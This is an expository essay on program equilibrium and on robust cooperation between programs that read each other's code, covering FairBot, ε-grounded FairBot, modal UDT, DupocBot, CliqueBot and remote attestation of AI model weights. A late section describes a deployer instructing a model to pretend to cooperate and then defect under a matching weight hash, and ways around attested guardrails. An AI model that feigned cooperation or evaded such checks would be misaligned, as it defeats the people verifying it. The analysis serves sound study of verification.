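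PrudentBot can't be redesigned as a modal agent that avoids this. Barasz and colleagues show that if a modal agent considers only how opponents treat *it*, and provably cooperates with FairBot, it also cooperates with CooperateBot. FairBot can prove that this agent will cooperate, so FairBot provably cooperates in return. CooperateBot provably cooperates too, and the agent has no other information to tell them apart. To distinguish conditional from unconditional cooperation, the agent has to consider how its opponent treats a third party, which is a good reason for real inspectors to look at behaviour outside the dilemma at hand.

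No program can do best against every opponent, because some opponents reward a program for how it behaves in other games. If two modal agents act differently against even one modal agent, some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. For example, TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot scores 3 against TrollBot, while PrudentBot, which defects against DefectBot, scores 1. Barasz and colleagues reply that one shouldn't expect a TrollBot to arise naturally, and they think PrudentBot is good enough for the modal agents one is likely to meet. This is plausible, but it depends on which opponents are common, and they don't prove it.

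### Simulating the opponent

Proofs about a program are hard to find unless its structure is clear. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. A program can instead run its opponent and copy what it does. Duclaux and colleagues regard the two approaches as closely related, since a successful simulation is a computational proof of what the simulated program does. But two programs that simply run each other will never finish, because each simulation starts another.

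*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes ε-grounded FairBot, a program that Oesterheld had published three years earlier. With a small probability ε, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program with ε-grounded FairBot's code as input and copies the resulting action.

When two of these programs meet, the first usually simulates the second, which usually simulates the first again, and so on. Each call has a chance ε of ending the chain, so the chance of reaching at least *n* nested simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. With ε = 0.1, fewer than 1% of games reach 50. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each program above it copies the move of the one it simulated, so both players cooperate every time.

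Let E be the expected number of nested simulations. With probability 1 − ε the program starts one, and that simulation then expects to start E more. So E = (1 − ε)(1 + E), which gives

E = (1 − ε)/ε.

This comes to 9 simulations for ε = 0.1 and 99 for ε = 0.01. Filan finds this wasteful because the programs simulate each other many times to reach a predictable result. Oesterheld replies that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and skip most of the work.

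A larger ε saves time but makes defection more profitable. A player who always defects meets a cooperating program with probability ε, and earns 5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε on average. This is less than 3 as long as ε is below one half. But occasional defection is harder to deter. If the opponent defects with some small probability *q* each time anyone runs it, it gains about 2*q* against a cooperator. The ε-grounded FairBot simulates a defection and copies it with probability (1 − ε)*q*, and the opponent loses about 3 each time this happens. To keep the opponent from gaining overall, 3(1 − ε) must be at least 2, so ε can be at most 1/3. At ε = 0.4, always defecting earns only 2.6, but defecting 10% of the time earns 3.014, compared with 3 for cooperating. Oesterheld allows ε up to 2/3 because a successful defector gets 4 instead of 5 in his version of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

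He also shows that this program and FairBot cooperate with each other. If PA proves that the simulating program cooperates, FairBot cooperates by definition. The simulating program then cooperates too, whether it acts immediately or copies FairBot. So if PA proves that the simulating program cooperates, it does cooperate. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem PA also proves that the simulating program cooperates, and both programs cooperate.

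However, the original PrudentBot defects against the simulating program, because that program occasionally cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld fixes this by having PrudentBot require only that the opponent defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ, where θ is no more than 1 − ε. These three programs then cooperate in every pairing, even though their programmers need not have agreed on a common method.

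### Several opponents

The simulating program may never finish when it has more than one opponent. If it simulates two opponents whenever it doesn't cooperate immediately, each call starts 2(1 − ε) new simulations on average. At ε = 0.1 that is 1.8, so simulations multiply faster than they end. Cooper and colleagues calculate that the chance of the process ever finishing is at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 11% here.

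The programs can coordinate when their simulations stop. Each program receives a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first number below ε. If the count is zero, it acts immediately. Otherwise, it simulates the programs on the same list with one or more numbers removed from the front. The simulated programs all reach the number below ε sooner, so the nesting can't go deeper than the original count. Many of these simulations are duplicates, and the expected running time is finite only if the program stores their results.

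The process resembles a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. Each program can see who defected in every earlier simulated round and respond to the whole history, for instance by punishing only the player who defected first. Oesterheld's original program saw only one previous action.

If all players share one list of random numbers, these programs can sustain any payoffs that the players could reach, even by coordinating at random, as long as each player gets strictly more than the others could hold them down to. Cooper and colleagues prove this result, a folk theorem much like Tennenholtz's. Without a shared list, some of these equilibria disappear.

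They illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate can instead defect and try to run off with 14, or hire a lawyer. If two pirates hire lawyers, everybody gets 9 whatever the third does, but one lawyer can't stop a defector. So if one pirate defects, the other two must both hire lawyers to punish him.

Suppose the first pirate's program uses its private random numbers to defect 75% of the time. Each of the other programs simulates it with its own random numbers and sees a defection at most 75% of the time. They detect defections independently, so both hire lawyers only about 56% of the time, and the first pirate averages 10.75. If the others punish by defecting instead, he averages about 10.66. Both averages are above 10, so full cooperation isn't an equilibrium. Cooper and colleagues extend this result to all programs that respond purely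 to simulations, as long as these programs can't punish anyone by refusing to halt. With shared random numbers, the pirates can punish together, and full cooperation is an equilibrium.

### Responding to behaviour alone

To prove such a general limit, Cooper and colleagues had to define what it means for a program to rely only on simulation. They call a program *simulationist* if it uses the other players' programs only by running them, and runs them only against programs in the game or other simulationist programs.

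Without this last restriction, a program could learn details of its opponent's code without reading it. Suppose the opponent is an ε-grounded FairBot, and the program is designed to find out whether the opponent's code contains the letter *q*. The program could create a third program that cooperates only with code containing a *q*, and then run the opponent against it. The opponent would usually run this third program and copy its answer, revealing whether its own code contains a *q*.

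The programs proposed for the case of shared random numbers aren't entirely behaviour-based. They may need to punish opponents that use private random numbers. No general method can tell whether an opponent's output depends on its private numbers, so the programs check whether the opponent reads them at all. They therefore treat a program that reads a private number and then ignores it differently from one that never reads it, although the two always act alike. The programs for the case without shared random numbers don't make this check.

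In the 2026 interview, Oesterheld says the approaches people intuitively find more robust are all "more behaviorist, at least" than comparing source code. Filan connects this to fairness in decision theory. Oesterheld agrees that the ideas are similar and says most people would probably want a decision problem to depend on behaviour, though he thinks this still isn't enough.

Tournaments provide some informal evidence that robustness is useful in practice. Oesterheld and Filan both recall contests where many entries searched the opponent's code for particular words or strings. Oesterheld believes that the winner of an early contest contained the words other programs looked for but defected anyway. FairBot would not have cooperated with that program. But in a later contest with strict limits on program length and running time, Filan found such tricks better than nothing for people who couldn't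 write a smarter program.

The main objection is that researchers have no agreed formal definition of robustness. Oesterheld reports that a game theorist who saw the work at a conference found this strange. Equilibrium has an exact definition, but "robust" in the title of Oesterheld's paper *Robust Program Equilibrium* refers only to an intuition. He says it is clear enough that a harmless change to a program shouldn't destroy cooperation. It is much less clear which changes are harmless, or how severely a program should punish an opponent that defects 5% more often.

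An extensional program is robust to changes in the opponent's code that don't affect the opponent's behaviour, but not necessarily to small changes in that behaviour. FairBot and ε-grounded FairBot are both extensional, but they respond differently to an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time. FairBot always defects because it can't prove that the opponent will cooperate. With ε = 0.1, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates 95.5% of the time. It is easier to exploit, though, because it cooperates even with DefectBot 10% of the time.

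The programs for several players also require a lot of coordination. Oesterheld tells Filan that if players choose slightly different values of ε, the simulations still halt but no longer correspond neatly to a repeated game. The players may then miss the payoffs they aimed for, even if every program responds only to what the others do.

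## Why judging by behaviour can still depend on how the code is written

A modal agent treats two opponents alike if Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove that they always act alike. But two programs may always act alike even though PA cannot prove it, or the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to find. An inspector who cares only about behaviour may then treat the programs differently, because she can verify what one will do but not the other.

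### Provably extensional problems

Suppose a decision problem has a list of actions and a list of outcomes ranked from best to worst. The problem is *provably extensional* if PA can prove that any two agents who take the same action get the same outcome. Newcomb's problem qualifies if the predictor runs the agent and fills box B when the agent takes one box, since the rules then guarantee $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking two. Any problem qualifies if its rules use only the result of running the agent, and not what can be proved about the agent.

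In 2009, Wei Dai proposed what became known as *updateless decision theory* (UDT), under which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it observed anything. Vladimir Slepnev devised a *modal* version, which chooses by searching for proofs. It goes through the outcomes from best to worst and, for each outcome, through the actions in a fixed order. It takes the first action that it can prove leads to the outcome it is considering. If it finds no such proof, it takes the first action in that order. No computer could run this procedure, because some of the searches would never end, but logicians can still work out what such an agent would do.

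In Newcomb's problem, the agent first looks for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000. If it found one, it would take that action and get $1,001,000, because PA proves only true statements. But no action yields that much when the predictor runs the agent, so there is no such proof. The agent then looks for a proof that some action yields $1,000,000, finds one for taking one box, and takes one box.

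Modal UDT does worse if the payoffs are hard to work out. Suppose action 1 pays $10 if PA is consistent and nothing otherwise, while action 2 always pays $5. PA is consistent, so action 1 pays $10 to anyone who takes it. If PA proved that action 1 leads to $10, the agent would take action 1. PA could then prove that the agent takes action 1 and gets $10, and therefore that PA is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. So the agent takes action 2 and gets $5. It would get $10 if it searched for proofs in PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent.

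Benja Fallenstein showed in 2014 that for every provably extensional problem, there is a true statement φ such that modal UDT gets the best outcome available to any agent if it searches for proofs in PA+φ, which is PA with φ as an extra axiom. One suitable φ states which outcome each action leads to.

1. Take an action that leads to the best available outcome. PA+φ proves that it does, because φ includes this fact and the problem is provably extensional. The agent will therefore find this proof unless it has already stopped.
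2. If the agent stopped earlier, it had found a proof that another action leads to an outcome at least as good, and it took that action. PA+φ proves only true statements, so the agent really gets that outcome.

This φ more or less contains the answers the agent needs. A follow-up post, *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, shows that less is enough. Modal UDT does at least as well as a rival modal theory on a provably extensional problem if its axioms can prove what the rival does there and what the rival gets. Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then found that the axioms needn't mention the problem. The agent can assume that PA is consistent, that PA+1 is consistent, and so on, and for any given problem finitely many of these assumptions are enough.

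No fixed number is enough for every problem, though, as *drnickbone's problems* (named after a LessWrong user) show. In one form, a predictor works out what a specified decision theory would do in the same problem and gives the top prize only to agents who do something else. Followers of that theory always lose, as in the game that punishes anyone who acts like the copy of a functional agent.

The prize depends only on the action, so the problem is provably extensional. If the named theory is modal UDT with particular axioms, a version with stronger axioms can prove which action the weaker version takes and choose another. Each problem therefore has a version of modal UDT that wins it, but no version wins them all. One can reply that the weaker version loses because it lacks the answer to a mathematical question, not because it is less wise, since an otherwise identical agent would win if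 told what the predictor had worked out.

### Predicting an agent by proof

The optimality result no longer holds if the predictor relies on what she can prove about the agent instead of running it. Suppose an agent has to press one of two buttons. In the *left problem*, it wins a prize if PA proves it will press the left button. In the *right problem*, it wins if PA proves it will press the right one. An agent can win either problem by always pressing the matching button, but no modal decision theory, meaning a rule that chooses based only on what is provable about its problem, can win both.

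1. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement. Every proof the theory looked for would then exist, in either problem, so the theory would press the same button in both.
2. PA can verify this reasoning. It therefore proves that if PA is inconsistent, the theory presses the same button in both problems.
3. Suppose the theory won both prizes. PA would then prove that it presses left in the left problem and right in the right problem.
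4. PA would therefore prove that the theory presses different buttons, and hence that PA is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, it can't.

An agent may even press the correct button in both problems and still lose one of them. One agent might be written to press right if PA is consistent and left if it isn't, and another simply to press right. PA is consistent, so both agents always press right. But only the second wins the right problem, because PA can't prove that the first presses right. The two agents have the same policy and get different payoffs, so the problem fails the formal test of fairness, even though the predictor only tries to predict which button each agent will press.

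FairBot also predicts its opponents by proof, so the optimality result doesn't carry over to program games.

### DupocBot and legible cooperation

For programs that people might actually write, the usual obstacle would be that a proof exists but is too long to find. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study programs that search only for proofs of limited length. *DupocBot*, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is a FairBot that considers only proofs of up to *k* characters. *CupodBot* cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most *k* characters that the opponent will defect.

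The budget can change the result even against the simplest opponents. With a budget of *k* = 10 characters, CupodBot cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. With a budget of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds a proof and defects.

With a large search budget, two DupocBots cooperate, as two FairBots do, and two CupodBots defect. Both results follow from the bounded version of Löb's theorem. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what DupocBot does against itself, and about 95% wrongly expected it to exhaust its search budget and defect.

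DupocBot also cooperates with CooperateBot if *k* is large enough, since the proof that CooperateBot cooperates is short. But DupocBot can defect against a different program that cooperates just as reliably, as in this example adapted from an argument by Duclaux and colleagues. *LongProofBot* ignores its opponent and searches for a proof of at most *k* characters that LongProofBot cooperates with DupocBot. It defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates.

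1. If such a proof existed, LongProofBot would find it and defect against DupocBot, so the proof would have a false conclusion. The proof system proves only true statements, so no such proof exists.
2. LongProofBot's search therefore fails, and it cooperates with everyone.
3. DupocBot looks for the same proof with the same budget. It finds nothing and defects.

CooperateBot and LongProofBot have the same policy, but CooperateBot gets 3 against DupocBot and LongProofBot gets 0. A DupocBot with a much larger budget would cooperate with both, because it could prove what LongProofBot does by writing out LongProofBot's entire failed search.

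LongProofBot is contrived, but DupocBot can have similar trouble with any program that cooperates because a search has failed. Duclaux and colleagues describe CupodTrollBot, which cooperates unless it can prove, in at most *k* characters, that its opponent is CupodBot. It always cooperates with DupocBot. To prove this, DupocBot would have to show within *k* characters that a search of the same length fails. If it could always do so for large *k*, then the proof system could also prove, in about *n* characters, that it has no proof of a contradiction up to about *n* characters long. Whether it can is an open question, so we don't know if DupocBot cooperates with CupodTrollBot.

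Critch and colleagues say that DupocBot rewards *legible* cooperation, meaning cooperation it can verify with its limited search. It does not reward opponents made of "spaghetti code", even if they would have cooperated. DupocBot also cooperates with a broad class of programs that reward legible cooperation, so Critch and colleagues imagine that DupocBots could powerfully affect any population that contains them. They leave open when such a population would evolve to the point where all its members reward legible cooperation.

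If a program is going to cooperate with DupocBot anyway, its designer has an incentive to make that easy to prove, because doing so raises the program's payoff from 0 to 3. DupocBot's own designer has conflicting incentives. A larger budget for proof search would help DupocBot cooperate with other conditional cooperators, but it could lower DupocBot's payoff against programs like LongProofBot, because DupocBot gets 5 when it can't prove that such a program cooperates and only 3 when it can.

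One could make the reward depend less on the length of the code. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* considers programs whose proof-search budget grows with the length of the opponent's code. It proves that any two such programs cooperate if their budgets are large enough and each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will. This allows for opponents with long code, but short programs such as LongProofBot can also require very long proofs.

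The order in which a program searches for a proof also matters if time is limited. Critch and colleagues' programs try all texts in alphabetical order, so the time needed to find a proof grows exponentially with its length. If the programs tried the right proof first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. A designer could therefore help by supplying a proof with the program, since checking a proof is much quicker than finding one.

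A program that a proof search can analyse may still be hard for people to understand. Critch and colleagues define another program, DIMCID, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They present it as an easy exercise that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues show that this is wrong, and that with a large enough budget DIMCID defects against every program:

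1. "If I cooperate, my opponent defects" is automatically true if DIMCID doesn't cooperate.
2. A proof that DIMCID defects can therefore be turned into a proof of this conditional, which makes DIMCID defect.
3. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, a proof that DIMCID defects exists, whatever the opponent does.

DIMCID is only a few lines long, and its own designers misread it.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

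Critch and colleagues conjectured that, at least for large *k*, DupocBot defects against CupodBot and CupodBot cooperates. The researchers couldn't rely on the programs' apparent symmetry, which suggests that they should take opposite actions, because both programs use the same proof checker. Swapping cooperation and defection in the programs' code doesn't swap them inside the checker.

Duclaux and colleagues solved the problem in 2026 with a proof system that treats the two actions symmetrically. They represent cooperation and defection by two symbols, and an axiom states that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, but not which is which. If somebody swaps the two symbols throughout a proof, the result is a valid proof of the swapped statement, with exactly the same length. The rest of the argument is short:

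1. DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot looks for a proof that DupocBot defects. Swapping the actions turns each of these statements into the other, so either both searches succeed or both fail.
2. If both succeed, DupocBot cooperates and CupodBot defects. But DupocBot would then have proved that CupodBot cooperates, which is false. The proof system proves only true statements, so this can't happen.
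3. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

This holds for every *k*, as long as both programs have the same budget, and Duclaux and colleagues confirmed it with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. With the payoffs used earlier, DupocBot gets 5 and CupodBot gets 0. CupodBot does cooperate, but DupocBot can't prove it, however large their shared budget. This is a more serious limit than spaghetti code, because CupodBot's code is as short and tidy as DupocBot's.

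The argument depends on the symmetry of the proof system. If proofs about defection were systematically longer than proofs about cooperation, one search could succeed while the other failed, and we would need another way to determine the outcome.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor usually has much more computing power than the agent. Gary Drescher suggested a version, *Agent Simulates Predictor*, in which the agent has more. The agent runs the predictor's entire procedure and learns what she has put in box B. Whatever it finds, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more, so it takes both. The predictor can't run the agent, but she can follow this argument, so she leaves box B empty. The agent gets $1,000, while a simple program that always takes only box B gets $1,000,000.

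Something similar can happen in bargaining. Suppose a person and an AI agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each gets that many dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The person doesn't know how the agent works, but has heard that it predicts people perfectly, so she writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and write 1. If the agent makes its best reply to her number, it does write 1, and its skill at prediction has left it with $1 while she gets $9.

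*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* formalizes Drescher's problem in two ways. One side uses PA, and the other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that PA proves only true statements.

- *The agent uses ZFC.* The predictor searches all proofs in PA, while the agent searches proofs in ZFC up to some large length limit. The agent can prove that the predictor will correctly foresee its choice. It concludes that taking one box leads to $1,000,000, so it takes one box and finds it full.
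- *The agent uses PA.* The predictor searches proofs in ZFC up to the limit, while the agent searches all proofs in PA. The predictor's search is finite, so PA can trace it step by step and prove what is in the box. The agent therefore takes both boxes. ZFC has a short proof that it will do so, and the predictor leaves the box empty.

The agent that uses PA proves that taking one box would have earned it nothing. This seems wrong, since a simple program that takes one box earns $1,000,000. It is a problem for the argument that the agent is right to take both boxes because it can't prove that ZFC is consistent and so has no reason to trust the predictor.

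It is debatable whether the problem is fair. It isn't obviously unfair to the agent that uses PA, which takes both boxes, as the predictor correctly foresees. But it may be unfair to complicated agents that take one box. If the predictor leaves the box empty whenever she finds no proof of what an agent will do, a one-boxer gets $1,000,000 if there is a short proof that it will take one box, but nothing if all such proofs are long. The problem then fails the formal test for the same reason as the game against DupocBot, even though the predictor wants to pay every one-boxer.

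Defenders of the problem reply that the predictor could learn from experience over a long series of rounds if she knows what happened in all the earlier ones. She might use a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them as it finds patterns. If an agent keeps following the same policy, she will eventually predict it correctly, however its code is written. For example, if she starts with no opinion about an agent and then sees it take one box 98 times in a row, a standard rule for such cases gives a 99% chance that it will do so again. She would assign the same probability to any other program with that record. In the long run, her predictions and the resulting payoffs depend only on the policy.

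This is a good reply for agents that face the same predictor many times, but it doesn't make each individual round fair. In the early rounds, the predictor has little evidence except the code, so programs that are easy to analyse still do better.

Learning also gives the agent a reason to take one box, but only while it expects more rounds. In a final round, an agent that cares only about its future payoffs has no reputation left to protect, so it takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this even with little computing power, and leaves the opaque box empty. If everyone knows which round is the last, taking one box in the round before it no longer improves any later prediction, and the same reasoning can remove the incentive to take one box in many earlier rounds.

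## Payoffs that depend on being exactly the same program

DupocBot defects against some cooperative programs only because it can't find a short enough proof. Other programs are designed to distinguish between opponents by their code. The simplest of them, *CliqueBot*, cooperates if the opponent's code matches its own character for character, and otherwise defects.

### CliqueBot

In the 1960s, Anatol Rapoport suggested that two fully rational players in the same situation would reason alike and therefore choose alike. The only possible results of a Prisoner's Dilemma would then be mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so he argued that each player should cooperate. To examine this argument without getting into free will, Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced the players with programs that can read each other. His program, MIRROR, cooperates only with itself.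 As his paper went to print, he discovered that R. P. McAfee had reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 article. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, call any program of this kind CliqueBot.

A program can't recognise itself by storing a complete copy of its own text, because the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. Howard therefore writes the program in two parts: a set of instructions, and the same instructions in quotation marks. The program checks that the opponent's text consists of the quoted passage without its quotation marks, followed by the same passage in quotation marks, a test that only its own text passes.

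He then imagines a tournament between five MIRRORs and five programs that always defect, in which each program plays every other program once. In his version of the game, mutual cooperation pays 2 and mutual defection pays 1. A defector earns 1 in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. A MIRROR earns 2 against each of the other four MIRRORs and 1 against each defector, for a total of 13.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, starts from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. He proves that two CliqueBots are an equilibrium with the argument given earlier. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who submits any other file faces defection and gets at most 1 instead of 3.

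The proof needs no assumption about what the new program does or how it works, which is CliqueBot's main advantage over FairBot. Comparing two files is quick even when they contain billions of numbers that nobody can interpret, but proving anything about how such a program behaves may be infeasible.

Players who submit the same file can still play different roles. Tennenholtz lets each program look up which player it represents, so one file can contain a separate instruction for every player. The file can also specify how the others should punish a player who submits a different file.

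### One changed character

Adding a comment to CliqueBot's code changes the file but not what the program does when it runs. Oesterheld gives Filan another example, in which one programmer writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". Both programmers had the same idea, but their programs defect against each other. The table gives the payoff to the program in each row.

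| | CliqueBot | CliqueBot with a comment | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot with a comment | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a fraction *x* of a program's opponents are CliqueBots and the rest are DefectBots, a CliqueBot earns on average

3*x* + 1 × (1 − *x*) = 1 + 2*x*.

A program that differs from CliqueBot by one character earns at most 1 point per game against either a CliqueBot or a DefectBot. If 90% of its opponents are CliqueBots, that one character lowers its average score by 1.8 points.

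The same calculation applies when a population splits into rival cliques. With ten equally large cliques, each member averages 1.2, although everybody would get 3 if they all used the same file. LaVictoire and colleagues compare such a population to an all-out war between incompatible cliques. If one clique has 60% of the population and another has 40%, their members average 2.2 and 1.8. If successful programs spread, the larger clique would grow and eventually take over, whichever file it used.

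CliqueBot and the program with the comment have different policies because, as Filan points out in the interview, each cooperates with its own text and defects against the other's. A program with a comment would have the same policy as CliqueBot if it compared its opponents with the original CliqueBot file, cooperating with that file and defecting against everything else. When this program meets CliqueBot, however, it gets 0 because CliqueBot defects against it, while another CliqueBot would get 3.

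The game therefore fails the formal test of fairness by 3 points. Choosing between cooperating and defecting against CliqueBot changes an outsider's payoff by only 1 point, so the payoff depends more on the outsider's code than on its choice.

One could object that two copies of a program are really one individual, which faces no dilemma. Howard replies that programs could compare only the part of their code that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, so two otherwise very different programs could recognise each other and cooperate. Comparing only this part also lets a CliqueBot match a copy that remembers different past games, as long as the part doesn't use those memories. A comparison of the whole programs would fail, because Howard counts stored data as part of a program. The economist Mikio Nakayama later generalised Howard's program to a "kinship-recognizing" one, which also cooperates with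 sufficiently similar programs.

Comparing only part of the code can create a weakness that CliqueBot doesn't have. Howard mentions the *green-beard effect* from biology, in which a gene gives its carriers a visible label, such as a green beard, and also makes them help others with the label. A mutant that has the beard but doesn't help others can exploit those that do. No program can exploit CliqueBot this way because CliqueBot uses the entire program as the label.

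### Hashes of weights

For an AI model, the natural file to compare is the one that contains its weights. Developers usually keep this file secret, and it may be hundreds of gigabytes long, but they can compare *cryptographic hashes* instead of exchanging the files themselves. A cryptographic hash is a short string that a standard procedure computes from a file. The widely used SHA-256 procedure returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, however long the file is. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that share one. Changing a single bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash, in no recognisable pattern.

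Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further, therefore changes the hash immediately. Each training step adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the model's error on some examples. If a step reduces one weight from 0.25 to 0.249995, the model may still give the same answers to nearly every question, but the stored bits are different, and so is the hash. Nobody can tell from the two hashes whether the developer made one tiny adjustment or trained a new model.

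Changing the numerical precision has the same effect. Computers store each weight in a fixed number of bits, and developers often use fewer bits to save memory. In the common 16-bit format, the nearest available number to 0.1 is about 0.09998, so converting the weights from 32 bits to 16 changes most of them slightly. Converting 16-bit weights to 32 bits keeps every value exactly the same, but each takes up twice the space, so even this conversion gives the file an unrelated hash. A computer that does the same arithmetic with both files still gets the same answers.

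### Remote attestation

A hash is useful only if it comes from the model that is running. In Tennenholtz's setup, one shared computer runs all the programs and gives each of them the others' true code. If the players used their own machines, one player could send CliqueBot's file to the other, run DefectBot instead, and get a payoff of 5.

*Remote attestation* is meant to prevent this. It relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor that even the machine's operating system can't read or alter. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) describe its three steps in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*.

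1. **Measurement.** When the protected environment loads a program, the hardware computes a hash of it. If there are several components, it often uses a chain, in which each new hash covers the previous hash and the next component. The final value then depends on everything loaded and on the order.
2. **Signature.** The hardware puts the measurement into a report and signs it with a secret key that the machine's owner can't extract. The program can also add a hash of its input and output, which ties a particular answer to the report. A certificate from the manufacturer or cloud provider shows that the key belongs to genuine hardware.
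3. **Comparison.** The inspector checks the signature and the certificate. She then compares the measurement with the one she expects, which she can compute herself if she has the program. If the report covers an answer, she also checks that its hash matches the answer she received.

Jin and colleagues built a system that uses attestation to show that a safety filter, or *guardrail*, has checked an AI agent's responses. In tests, the system detected a changed line of guardrail code in all 10 attempts. It also detected a changed byte in the attestation report in all 100 attempts, and a changed response in another 100 out of 100. Running inside the protected environment made the system about a third slower on average.

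If the checks succeed, the inspector has evidence of what the machine loaded at launch. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of this evidence depends on the security of the environment, trust in the manufacturer and whether the inspector's list of expected measurements is up to date.

Attestation is harder for large models because they mostly run on specialised AI chips rather than ordinary processors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes Nvidia's H100 as the most relevant existing option, since its protected environment is on the AI chip itself. The manufacturer fuses keys into each chip, and the chip checks the signature on its basic software at startup. The paper still concludes that attestation on AI chips needs more research before regulators could rely on it.

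Somebody might also alter a model's weights after they are checked, if an ordinary processor does the checking and then passes them to the AI chip. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes to prevent this by checking the weights on the same chip that runs the model.

### What a matching hash doesn't show

A matching hash of the weights shows which weights the machine loaded, but the same model can behave very differently depending on the deployer's instructions in its prompt and any tools it can use, such as a web browser or a payment system. One company could instruct a model to cooperate with its copies, while another instructs the same model to pretend to cooperate and then defect. If CliqueBot compares only hashes of weights, it will cooperate with the second company's agent, just as green-bearded altruists would help a mutant that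 has the beard but not the altruism.

The measurement can include the prompt, the tools and the surrounding code, but developers often want to keep some of these secret. In Jin and colleagues' system, the hardware measures the guardrail and the code around it before loading the developer's private agent, so the developer can replace the agent without changing the measurement. The system also calls GPT-5.1 over the internet, and the report can show which service the code contacts but not which weights the service uses. Jin and colleagues let the user decide whether to trust such a service.

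Even with a complete measurement, the inspector doesn't know how the program will behave. The filter Jin and colleagues used caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their test, so a user could have perfect proof that the filter ran and still receive an unsafe answer. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their system as a proof of safety, since a malicious developer can also study the public guardrail and find ways around it.

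The original measurement can also become incomplete after launch. If the program can download new instructions or rewrite its own memory, the measurement soon describes only part of it. A fresh report for each answer helps only if the measured code controls everything added later.

The machine's owner may also be able to tamper with the hardware. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that trusted execution environments are not secure by design against somebody with physical access, so an inspector has to judge the machine's location separately. AI developers that run models in their own data centres have this access. Even if the hardware is sound, the owner may ignore the program's output. An attested CliqueBot can output "cooperate" while its owner defects, unless the other player accepts only actions that come with a signed report.

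Inspectors who care about behaviour can use attestation differently. Jin and colleagues mention *attestable audits*, a 2025 proposal in which the hardware certifies that the model a user is talking to has passed a set of tests. Two models with different hashes can then receive the same treatment if both pass. The certificate still applies to one exact model, so a developer who changes the weights slightly has to run the tests again, but the changed model can qualify by passing them.

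### Lists of accepted hashes

An obvious repair for CliqueBot is to accept a list of programs instead of only one. The comment and the reordered condition would then not prevent cooperation, as long as each version lists the others. LaVictoire and colleagues consider this repair brittle, because the designers of any two programs still have to anticipate each other. They also warn that the list should contain only programs that would cooperate in return.

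Lists of accepted programs are difficult to set up with hashes when two programs have to list each other. Suppose Alice wants her program to accept Bob's, and Bob wants his to accept Alice's. Each file must contain the other's hash, but inserting a hash into either file changes that file's own hash, so the other file's entry for it no longer matches. Howard describes a pair of programs that recognise each other but not themselves, and the same method would avoid this problem. Each program could reconstruct the other's text and compute its hash while running, but one person would have to design both, or the two designers would have to agree on a common template.

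Alice and Bob could instead keep the lists in separate files that the hashes don't cover. Then neither can tell from the other's hash whether the other's list still includes their program, so Bob could remove Alice's program from his list and defect.

Keeping the lists current also takes work. If 20 developers each release a new version every month, the other 19 developers have to update their lists after each release, which makes 380 updates a month. If a developer forgets one of these updates, cooperation turns into defection.

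Developers could avoid most of this by appointing a registry. Each program would store only the registry's public key, use it to check signatures, and cooperate with any program whose hash the registry has signed. If the registry signed every program that passed a behavioural test, payoffs would again depend mostly on behaviour, although an untested program would do worse than a signed one that behaves identically. The registry would have a lot of power, because it could exclude any program by refusing to sign it.

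### Cooperation by degree

CliqueBot's comparison has only two possible results. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) instead studies agents whose only information about their opponent is a single number measuring how differently the two make the decision at hand. In the paper's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 instead of 5, and the other payoffs are still 3, 1 and 0.

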